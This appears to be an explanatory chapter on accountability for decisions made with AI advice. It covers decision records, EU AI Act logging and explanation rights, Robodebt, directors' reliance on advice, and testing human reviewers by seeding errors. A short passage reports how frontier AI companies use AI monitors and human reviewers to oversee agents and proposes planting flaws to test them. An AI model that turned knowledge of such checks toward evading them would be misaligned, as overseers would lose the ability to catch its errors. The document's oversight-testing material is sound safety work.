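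The analyst asks 200 randomly chosen patients at the clinic whether they would move to another of the group's clinics, and 120 say yes. If 60% moved, closing the clinic would save $180,000 a year. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the saving could be roughly $60,000 to $300,000, and some patients who say they would move may not. The brief's estimate of how many would move was too high, and the chief executive's guess of half was somewhat too low.

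She now leans towards keeping the clinic open, so she asks the head of planning, who favours closing it, to make his case. He points out that the landlord wants an answer about renewing the lease within four months, and that after that the group would be committed for another five years. Neither her note nor the brief had considered this. He doesn't change her mind about closure, but he does show her the risk of waiting. She decides against closing the clinic on the present evidence and asks for a costed plan for opening four days a week, due at least a month before the landlord's deadline.

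## Recording the decision and assigning responsibility when it goes wrong

The chief executive has kept the clinic open, but in a year that may look like a mistake. By then the analyst may have left, the developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote the brief, and the chief executive's memory of her reasons will have changed. Anyone who wants to judge her decision fairly will need an account written when she made it.

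### What the record must hold

A stranger should be able to work out from the record what she knew, what she didn't know and why she decided as she did. For the clinic, it might look like this:

| Entry | Clinic closure |
|---|---|
| Question | "Should we close this clinic?", put to the AI system with the board's savings target |
| System and version | The group's licensed language model, version 4.2, with document search. Run on 28 April at 10:05. Request and search log attached. |
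| Advice as shown | Close. Net saving of $540,000 a year if four in five patients move to our other clinics. Unedited brief and disclosure page attached. |
| Sources checked, and by whom | The planning analyst checked 18 of the 40 claims on 30 April, including all eight that could change the decision. She found no source for "four in five". The 15% rise in missed appointments covers only the first three months. Nobody checked the other 22 claims. |
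| New evidence | The analyst's survey of 200 patients, 11 May: 120 say they would move. Likely saving $180,000 (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). |
| Disagreements | Chief executive's note of 27 April, before the brief: 65% sure we should keep it open, would close for a saving of $300,000. Head of planning, 13 May: close, because a new lease commits us for five years. |
| Decision and reasons | Don't close on present evidence. The likely saving is well below $300,000, and some patients who say they would move may not. Costed plan for opening four days a week due by 31 July. |
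| Owner and time | The chief executive, 14 May, 16:20. The landlord needs an answer by 1 September. |

Most of the record already exists in the disclosure page and the analyst's notes, so completing it might take half an hour. The group should keep a copy of the advice because nobody can reliably recreate it. The record should also include the 22 unchecked claims, since a later reader would otherwise assume the analyst had checked everything.

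If software also acts on the decision, the record has to extend beyond it. The book preprint *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to the action and its effect, with a separate entry each time one AI agent hands work to another.

A nurse who handles 400 referral letters a day can't write a page about each, but software can store the letter, the system's answer, her answer and the time she took. The hospital could also ask her for a one-line reason on a few letters chosen at random, whether or not she agreed with the system, so that the extra writing doesn't discourage her from overriding it.

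### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The Act doesn't list what each entry must contain for most systems, but logs from systems that identify people remotely by their physical features must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

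Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months under Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act, unless another law sets a different period. For listed uses such as recruitment and credit, these duties have been postponed to December 2027. Six months is short for a disputed decision. In the nH Predict case, a judge ruled on one patient's care more than a year after her insurer stopped paying.

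A log is good evidence that someone accepted AI advice with little or no review, for example if it shows that a loan officer opened a file and accepted the system's refusal nine seconds later. It's much less useful if she spent six minutes on the file, because it won't show why she refused the loan.

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions made using AI. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the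 GDPR, Article 86 applies even when the decision wasn't solely automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an officer sign the decision.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems. But people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action, according to *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium). BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer body, calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively.

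A bank that kept only its logs could say what score the system gave, but it would have to reconstruct the officer's reasons months later. If the officer had written "refused because rent takes 60% of income; score also low", the bank could answer the applicant in an afternoon. Article 86 gives the bank a reason to keep such a note, though it doesn't require one.

### Tracing blame for a failed closure

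Suppose the chief executive had accepted the brief and closed the clinic. A year later, only half of the patients have moved to the group's other clinics, so the closure has saved nothing, and several people with diabetes have stopped seeing a doctor. The board asks an investigator who was to blame. Five parties had a part in the decision: the developer of the language model, the supplier that built a briefing product around it, the hospital group, the planning analyst and the chief executive.

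The mistake was the four-in-five assumption. The investigator needs to find out what each party knew about it, or about the risk of such errors, and what each could have done.

If the developer warned customers that the model sometimes produces figures without a source, it has done much of what the group could expect. The developer would deserve more blame if it had advertised that every figure came from a document. The supplier might have had a feature that marked unsupported claims but turned it off because customers disliked the clutter. The group bought the product without testing it and let staff put the savings target into the request.

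The analyst is at fault if she wrote "checked" beside the assumption without looking for a source, but she did her job if she reported that it had none. If her manager gave her one hour to check 40 claims, the manager bears most of the blame for any error she missed. The chief executive bears most of the blame for the closure if she read the analyst's warning and closed the clinic without asking any patients, regardless of what the supplier did with its software.

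Any of several people could therefore be mainly at fault for the same closure, and the investigator would need the decision record to tell which. One party's blame also doesn't reduce another's, so the chief executive's failure to ask patients doesn't excuse a supplier that hid the missing source.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, often falls on someone other than the person held accountable. In common-law countries an employer is usually liable for its employees' careless work, so a patient harmed by the closure would normally claim against the group, not the analyst. The group could try to recover money from the supplier, but software contracts commonly cap what the supplier must pay and exclude lost profits.

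The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury and certain other losses, but a company couldn't use it to recover savings it expected but didn't make. The group would probably bear most of its own loss even if the supplier were mainly to blame, so it should negotiate the cap on the supplier's liability before it buys.

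### Many hands, learning machines and the nearest operator

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum describes four barriers to accountability. First, so many people contribute to a computer system that no one person seems to have caused the harm, a problem known as "many hands". Second, people treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Third, they blame the computer itself. Fourth, companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for it.

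One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, the removal of hardware safety devices, poor testing and the manufacturer's slow response to reports all contributed. Nissenbaum thought the barriers to accountability could be overcome. She proposed explicit standards of care for software, strict liability for defects, and a clear distinction between being accountable and being liable to pay compensation.

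Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour to control it. A learning machine changes through experience, so its manufacturer and operator may be unable in principle to predict what it will do. In that case, Matthias argues, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

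Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person, who becomes what she calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the idea to accidents including the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish shows that they got more attention than the plane's design, which had left them out of practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment. Green's warning that agencies can blame the overseers of flawed algorithms is much the same.

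Matthias and Elish could both be right, because if nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, people may feel more pressure to blame someone who was nearby.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that the responsibility gap is not inevitable, because whether anyone is responsible for an artificial agent depends on human choices about how to design it, when to use it and who answers for it. An organisation could refuse to use a system until a named person has accepted responsibility for it.

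This works well for the clinic brief. The developer can predict that some briefs will contain wrong claims, even though it can't predict which of the 40 claims will be wrong. A group that acts on an unchecked brief therefore takes a known risk and can answer for taking it, even though nobody foresaw the particular error. Similarly, dog owners know that dogs bite, even if they don't know whom their own dog will bite.

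Even when everyone tests, checks and decides carefully, a rare error can still get through. A named owner can then explain what happened and put it right, and strict liability can ensure that someone pays. But punishing the owner would make her the crumple zone, taking the blame for an error despite having acted carefully. Good organisation can ensure that someone answers for every decision, even when nobody deserves blame for the result.

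### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients, was simple enough to explain without Matthias's theory. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the year or a period of employment, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Her earnings average A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$500 in every fortnight on benefits.

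Staff used to have several chances to catch this. According to the Royal Commission's report, as excerpted in the campaign group Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compliance officers used to contact the recipient, examine the file and ask employers for information. They used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt applied averaging automatically unless the recipient disproved the figure, sometimes for income from five years earlier. A pilot suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. A whistleblower said that officers weren't allowed to check results against evidence people had already supplied.

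Human Services, the department that paid benefits, developed the scheme with Social Services, the department that handled the policy. Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 its minister, Scott Morrison, approved further work on the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, then told two Social Services officials that the revised plan wouldn't use averaging. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the draft for Cabinet.

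By the time a Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March, both officials had realised that it still included averaging and had accepted Human Services' view that this was legal. In 2017 Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during his investigation of the scheme. The Ombudsman then found the scheme consistent with the law. The scheme ran until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

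The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that he had let Cabinet be misled. He knew that Social Services had said the law would have to change, and in the commission's view he should have asked why, less than six weeks later, the unexplained advice in a new document was that it wouldn't. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that he wasn't a lawyer, that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and that ministers relied on departments to settle such differences. The committee worked from summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached documents.

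It adds that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better, and he could hardly have been blamed for accepting that. This is a fair defence of him, but it reflects poorly on how Cabinet worked. It also suggests that asking the same advisers would have been a weak check. The commission thinks that with competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only after a change in the law, if at all. A requirement to record why the advice had changed since the last version would also have helped, because everyone who read it would have seen the reversal.

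Few people faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared Morrison and three other officials of corruption. It didn't refer either case to prosecutors, because a criminal court couldn't hear key admissions made during the investigation. A separate inquiry found that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to the welfare organisation ACOSS. Two former heads of Human Services committed 25 of the breaches, but had left the service and could not be sanctioned. SBS reports that four officials who were still serving were sanctioned.

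Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that ministers can escape responsibility by saying nobody advised them. Poor records make that easier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence that it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefs. The government produced more than 958,000 documents and the commission heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

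Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would suit any organisation that uses AI advice. Under one, departments should document the assumptions behind savings estimates and the sources of the data, which would have exposed the clinic's four-in-five figure at once. Under another, a department that receives draft legal advice should, within three months, either have it finalised or record why not. Likewise, if the chief executive commissioned a second AI brief and then dropped it, her record should include the brief and her reason for dropping it.

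### How far directors may rely on advice

Company law deals with the same question about directors that the two inquiries considered about Morrison. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside adviser, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care.

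The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive. They had no written valuation and hadn't read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they were grossly negligent and couldn't rely on his presentation as a report, partly because he didn't know the essential terms. Delaware has since let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, so directors in a similar case today might pay nothing. But the court's reasoning about reports still applies when an executive presents an AI brief she hasn't checked.

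Australian law requires more of directors. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, a court presumes that reliance on an employee or professional adviser was reasonable if the director had good grounds to think them competent, acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had also missed the error. The Federal Court held that the directors should have read and understood the accounts themselves. A director who reads only an AI summary of the accounts would probably not meet this standard.

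Both statutes are written for advice that comes from people. An AI system isn't an employee, and it's hard to call it a "person" with professional competence under section 141(e). Florian Möslein argued in *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018) that directors must oversee how the company selects and uses AI but needn't understand every detail of its code. More recent legal commentators mostly advise directors to have a qualified person check AI output rather than treat it as expert advice.

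If the hospital group were a Delaware corporation, its board would therefore be safest relying on the planning analyst's checked report rather than directly on the brief. The directors would still need to believe that the analyst was competent to judge the brief. Section 141(e) protects directors, so it wouldn't cover the chief executive for her decisions as a manager.

### Defensive records and reasons written afterwards

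People who expect an investigator to read their notes may protect themselves by adding a caveat to every sentence, or by giving their real opinion only by telephone. Australian officials have long argued that the possible release of documents discourages frank written advice.

O'Donovan (2023), in *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution*, thinks Robodebt disproves the claim that confidentiality makes advice frank. The officials who wrote the main documents knew that Cabinet confidentiality protected them, and much of the legal advice was privileged, yet the Royal Commissioner found no sign of full and frank advice in this material. O'Donovan calls the case an ideal control experiment, which goes too far, since there was no comparison group and the officials were under heavy pressure to deliver savings. The case does show that secrecy isn't enough to make people speak frankly, but it leaves open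 whether publicity sometimes makes them more cautious.

Defensive notes can also be useful. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Insight 8* notes that good records protect employees who later have to account for their actions. An analyst who wants to protect herself will write "I found no source for this", which the chief executive needs to know. Fixed entries and a one-page limit leave less room for caveats that protect the writer without informing the reader. *Accountability demands putting it in writing*, published in Pearls and Irritations, includes a proposal by Andrew Podger, a former senior public servant, that would require written records of significant oral advice and ministers' oral decisions, to stop advice from moving to the telephone.

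Reasons written after the decision are a harder problem, because the writer may sincerely believe them. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed over the rejected face and asked for the reasons for the choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many who didn't notice explained why they preferred the face they hadn't chosen, and some mentioned features that only that face had. An executive who closes a clinic can also mistake a good justification for her actual motive, even though that decision takes far more thought than choosing a photograph.

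A language model adds to the problem, because it can write persuasive reasons for either decision in seconds. The chief executive should write her reasons herself, in a few sentences. A reader can then compare them with her note of 27 April and see whether she kept to the threshold she had set.

Writing down reasons can be useful even if they didn't prompt the decision. The board can check whether the reasons support the decision, and someone who can't find a convincing reason may change her mind while there is still time. So she has to write her reasons before the group acts, and nobody should edit them once the results are in. If the landlord offers a shorter lease in June, the group adds a new dated entry and leaves the 14 May entry unchanged.

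## Testing whether the review catches errors

A decision record can show that the nurse opened a referral letter, spent a minute on it and approved the AI system's answer, but not whether she would have noticed a wrong answer. In the opinion piece *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) argues that an untested review is just a signature, and that executives who report human review as a safeguard should be able to show their reviewers catching errors.

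Most organisations, including the companies that build the most advanced AI, seem unable to show that their review catches errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) explains that these companies use AI monitors to check what their AI agents do and to pass possible problems to people. It reports that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of those people. It proposes planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people.

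### What to measure

The basic way to test the review of a stream of cases is to seed it with errors. Someone outside the review team takes old letters with known right answers, changes the names and dates, attaches wrong answers and mixes them in with the day's real letters. The share that the nurse corrects is her catch rate. The seeded errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, including omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, so a test made up only of wrong words could overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

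The hospital also needs to know whether the review catches real mistakes. A second nurse can sort a random sample of letters without seeing the system's answers or the first nurse's, and a third person can settle any disagreements. This also shows where the first nurse changed a right answer from the system to a wrong one, which a test with seeded errors can't show.

The second nurse may miss the same things as the first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a clinician checking an AI system, or the reverse, adds safety only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If both overlook a vaguely described symptom, a tester may not think to seed that error either. Later events can expose some of these shared mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies should record defects in AI-written work, how serious they are and how long they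 took to be discovered. A hospital could similarly check which "routine" patients turned out to be seriously ill.

Software can record how long the nurse spends on each letter. If a proper check takes ten minutes and she typically spends 40 seconds, she isn't checking properly. A long time is weaker evidence of a proper check, because she may have left the letter open while answering the telephone.

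Finally, the hospital should compare how well the nurse and the system each do alone with how well the nurse does using the system. *HeartAgent* (2026) reports such a comparison for an AI system that suggests heart diagnoses. On 100 clinical notes, the system's top three diagnoses included the right one 59.7% of the time, compared with 65% for two cardiologists working together without the system and about 77% for the same cardiologists with its help. The test included only two cardiologists, so the result may not apply to others.

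The hospital should choose its measure of success before it sees the results, because reviewers may outperform the AI on one measure but not another, and the hospital could honestly report either result. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people used AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With the AI, they typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings. But when they used it to check their own finished work, they often did better than the AI alone at counting awakenings, which matters for diagnosis.

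### Two criteria for success

Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound experiment, propose that human oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone.

Their own results show why the choice of comparison matters. When the AI became less reliable, the doctors using it did better than the AI alone but worse than doctors working unaided. Compared with the AI alone, their review counted as a success, although patients would have been better off without the AI. It's easy to beat an AI that is usually wrong, so an organisation that can use either the person or the AI alone should expect the combination to beat both. If it doesn't, the organisation needs another reason to combine them, such as speed or the patient's claim to human attention.

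### Ten thousand letters

Suppose the hospital's system sorts 10,000 letters, about 25 days' work, and gets 400 wrong. The hospital adds 60 seeded errors, and the reviewers catch 39, or 65%. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could be from about 53% to 77%. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, they correct 260 of the 400 and miss 140.

Reviewers also introduce errors. The system gets 9,600 letters right, and if reviewers wrongly override 2% of these, they add 192 errors. The total is then 332, compared with 400 without review. If they wrongly override 3%, they add 288 errors, and the total rises to 428, which is more than the hospital would have had without review.

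| Out of 10,000 letters | No review | Reviewers wrongly override 2% | Reviewers wrongly override 3% | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors that get through | 400 | 140 | 140 | 382 |
| Errors added by overrides | 0 | 192 | 288 | 434 |
| Total errors | 400 | 332 | 428 | 816 |
| Answers overridden | 0 | 452 (4.5%) | 548 (5.5%) | 452 (4.5%) |

Review reduces the number of errors when *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of right answers that they spoil. With a 4% error rate and a 65% catch rate, reviewers can spoil up to 2.7% of the right answers before review adds more errors than it removes. If the system's error rate fell to 1%, that limit would fall to about 0.7%. Reviewers who work exactly as before could therefore start adding more errors than they remove after a software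 update.

Whether review helps can also depend on the catch rate, which is estimated at 53% to 77%. If reviewers spoil 2% of right answers, the total is between 284 and 380 errors, so review helps across that whole range. If they spoil 3%, the total is between 380 and 476, and 60 seeded errors are too few to show whether review helps.

The hospital must also compare these totals with the number of errors nurses make without the system. If nurses alone would get 500 of the 10,000 letters wrong, a total of 332 is better than either alternative. If they would get only 300 wrong, adding the AI has made the results less accurate, though the hospital may not have enough nurses to manage without it.

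An error count also gives every error the same weight. Suppose all 400 of the system's errors mark an urgent letter "routine", all the reviewers' errors mark a routine letter "urgent", and a missed urgent letter does ten times as much harm as a wasted early appointment. Without review, the harm equals 4,000 wasted appointments. With reviewers who wrongly change 3% of the system's right answers, it equals 1,688, so the review is worth having even though it increases the number of errors.

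### Why an override rate proves little

Organisations often report how frequently reviewers override the system, because software can count overrides without anyone checking which answers were right. In the table, reviewers who wrongly override 2% of right answers change 452 answers in total. Someone who reversed the system's answer on 452 letters picked at random would have the same override rate, 4.5%, but would correct only about 18 errors and add 434. That would leave more than twice as many errors as the system made alone.

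A low override rate is just as ambiguous, as with the loan officer who nearly always agreed with the credit score. Setting a target makes the rate even less informative. If managers expected nurses to override 5% of answers, a nurse short of time could meet the target by reversing a few doubtful ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, so frequent overrides aren't a sign of good judgement either.

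The share of overrides that were right is a much more useful measure. When there are only two possible answers, each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds an error, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the table, 260 of 452 overrides are right (58%) when reviewers wrongly override 2% of right answers, and 260 of 548 (47%) when they wrongly override 3%. The radiologists who overrode their AI tool in about 2% of scans were right nearly nine times in ten, and that accuracy, rather than the override rate, is the evidence that they helped.

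A second nurse could judge a random sample of 200 overridden letters in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. The hospital should mix in letters that the first nurse approved, so that the second nurse doesn't know that every letter was overridden. It would still need the seeded errors, because correct overrides don't show how many mistakes the first nurse missed.

### Fictional threats at airports

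*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces seeding to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent. Airports now use it on a large scale through a method called threat image projection, in which software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was one of the added images.

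In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, which is good evidence that the scores measure a real skill. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, so a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors will probably catch fewer than 90% of real errors.

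The study doesn't show that the tests themselves made screeners better. Average scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have become familiar with the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a benefit. In its experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Only one display in ten contained a T, and people tend to miss rare targets. Some students also saw a block of 50 extra displays with feedback, half of which contained a T. Others saw 50 extra displays with feedback, all containing a T, scattered among the ordinary ones. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

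In a further experiment with two target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. So seeding might make nurses better at noticing the kinds of error the hospital seeds, but do little for other kinds. If a hospital seeded only missed cancers, for example, its nurses might not get better at spotting missed infections.

Airports have also had trouble keeping the tests running. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of US airports sent no data from their fictional-threat tests in fiscal year 2013. Officials blamed new X-ray machines that weren't compatible with the software, so some airports had switched the tests off for long periods. The agency responsible had no process for checking whether every airport had reported its results.

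### What can go wrong

A seeded error could do harm if it passes review and someone acts on it. At the airport in the study by Buser and colleagues, a screener who found a fictional item had to look at the bag again without it, in case the bag also held a real threat. The hospital is safer using old letters under invented names, because no patient is waiting for the answer. Its software should also stop every seeded letter before it reaches the booking office, and somebody should count the seeded letters at the end of the day. If the hospital instead altered the answer on a real patient's letter and the software failed to stop it, the error could delay that patient's treatment.

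Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 test images. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay in plain sight on a purse. A screener can score well by looking for such flaws instead of weapons. A nurse might similarly notice that seeded letters always arrive on Mondays or mention a doctor who has retired.

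People can also reveal the test. GAO reports that screeners at 40 American airports did worse on covert tests after a contractor took over from local staff. Officials suspected that the earlier tests hadn't stayed secret, and some airports had struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The hospital should tell its nurses that it seeds errors but not when, and should regularly replace the letters. If nurses catch 90% of seeded errors but the blind second judgements show that they catch only half of the real ones, the seeded errors are too easy.

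Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their test scores, but doing the same to people who review AI advice could make their reviews worse. A nurse who fears punishment for every missed error can protect herself by overriding any advice that looks slightly odd. Suppose she reviews 10,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, and this habit raises the share of errors she catches from 65% to 75% and the share of correct answers she wrongly overrides from 2% to 4%. Her test score improves, but the total number of errors after her review rises from 332 to 484.

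Punishment is also unfair when it rests on a few cases. A nurse who catches 65% of errors on average will, by chance, catch five or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time. Buser and colleagues found that rough comparisons between screeners took about 100 tests each, and that comparisons with consequences for individuals took 214 on average. At the example's rate of 60 seeded errors in 25 days, one nurse would need about 18 working weeks to see 214. Until then, the results are more reliable for judging the whole arrangement than for judging any one person in it.

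### After a failed test

The hospital should decide in advance what counts as failure and what follows from it, because managers who depend on the system will be tempted to excuse a poor result. Neely recommends setting thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. Similarly, airport screeners in the EU who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Retraining makes sense if a nurse doesn't know what to look for, but not if she misses errors because she has only 72 seconds per letter.

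If she misses more errors when letters arrive quickly or towards the end of a shift, she needs fewer letters or more breaks. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting fictional threats after ten minutes. Choosing a different system may also reduce the amount she has to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's for each to reach 76% reliability.

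More time won't help if reviewers are looking at the wrong things. In an experiment described in the same paper, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A nurse who misses seeded errors even after spending ten minutes on each letter may need the patient's earlier test results beside the letter, or a note of which words led the system to choose "routine".

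The review may also fail mostly in one kind of case. If nurses catch most errors in letters about adults but few in letters about children, the hospital can use the system only for adults. If no change makes the review good enough and the system alone is too inaccurate, the hospital should withdraw the system. If the system alone is accurate enough and the reviewers make the results worse, the hospital could end the review. It would then have to meet the legal duties on automated decisions and give patients another way to reach a person. The hospital should test again after any of these changes except withdrawal.

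Reviewers may pass every test and still be slow to notice when a system starts to fail. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice this, because they can monitor results across many patients. If the system usually marks 20% of letters "urgent" and that drops to 12% in a week, somebody should investigate, even if no nurse has complained.

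### When there is only one decision

The chief executive has no error rate for clinic closures, but the hospital group can test parts of the process that led to her decision. A colleague could alter a copy of the next AI brief before the planning analyst checks it, for example by changing a rent figure or deleting a warning that half the clinics in a study sent no data. The colleague would keep a sealed list of the changes and reverse them before anyone used the brief.

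Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested several AI systems this way. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had the systems review the papers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything. The group should therefore also count the sound claims that its analyst rejects.

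One planted error gives little evidence of how well she checks. If the group produces 12 such briefs a year and plants five errors in each, it will have 60 results, enough for the same rough estimate as with the letters. The colleague should note which sources she opened, because she checks only ten of the 32 less important claims and so won't look at about two-thirds of the errors planted there. She misses those because of the sampling plan, but if she opens the lease and still misses a false rent figure, she didn't check it properly.

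The group can also test the chief executive's forecasts. If she writes down probabilities for events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as a 70% chance that the landlord accepts a shorter lease, she can later see whether about 70% of the events she rated 70% likely happened. She may need several years to collect enough forecasts. Some can never be checked, such as her estimate that 60% of the patients would move if the clinic closed, because she kept it open.
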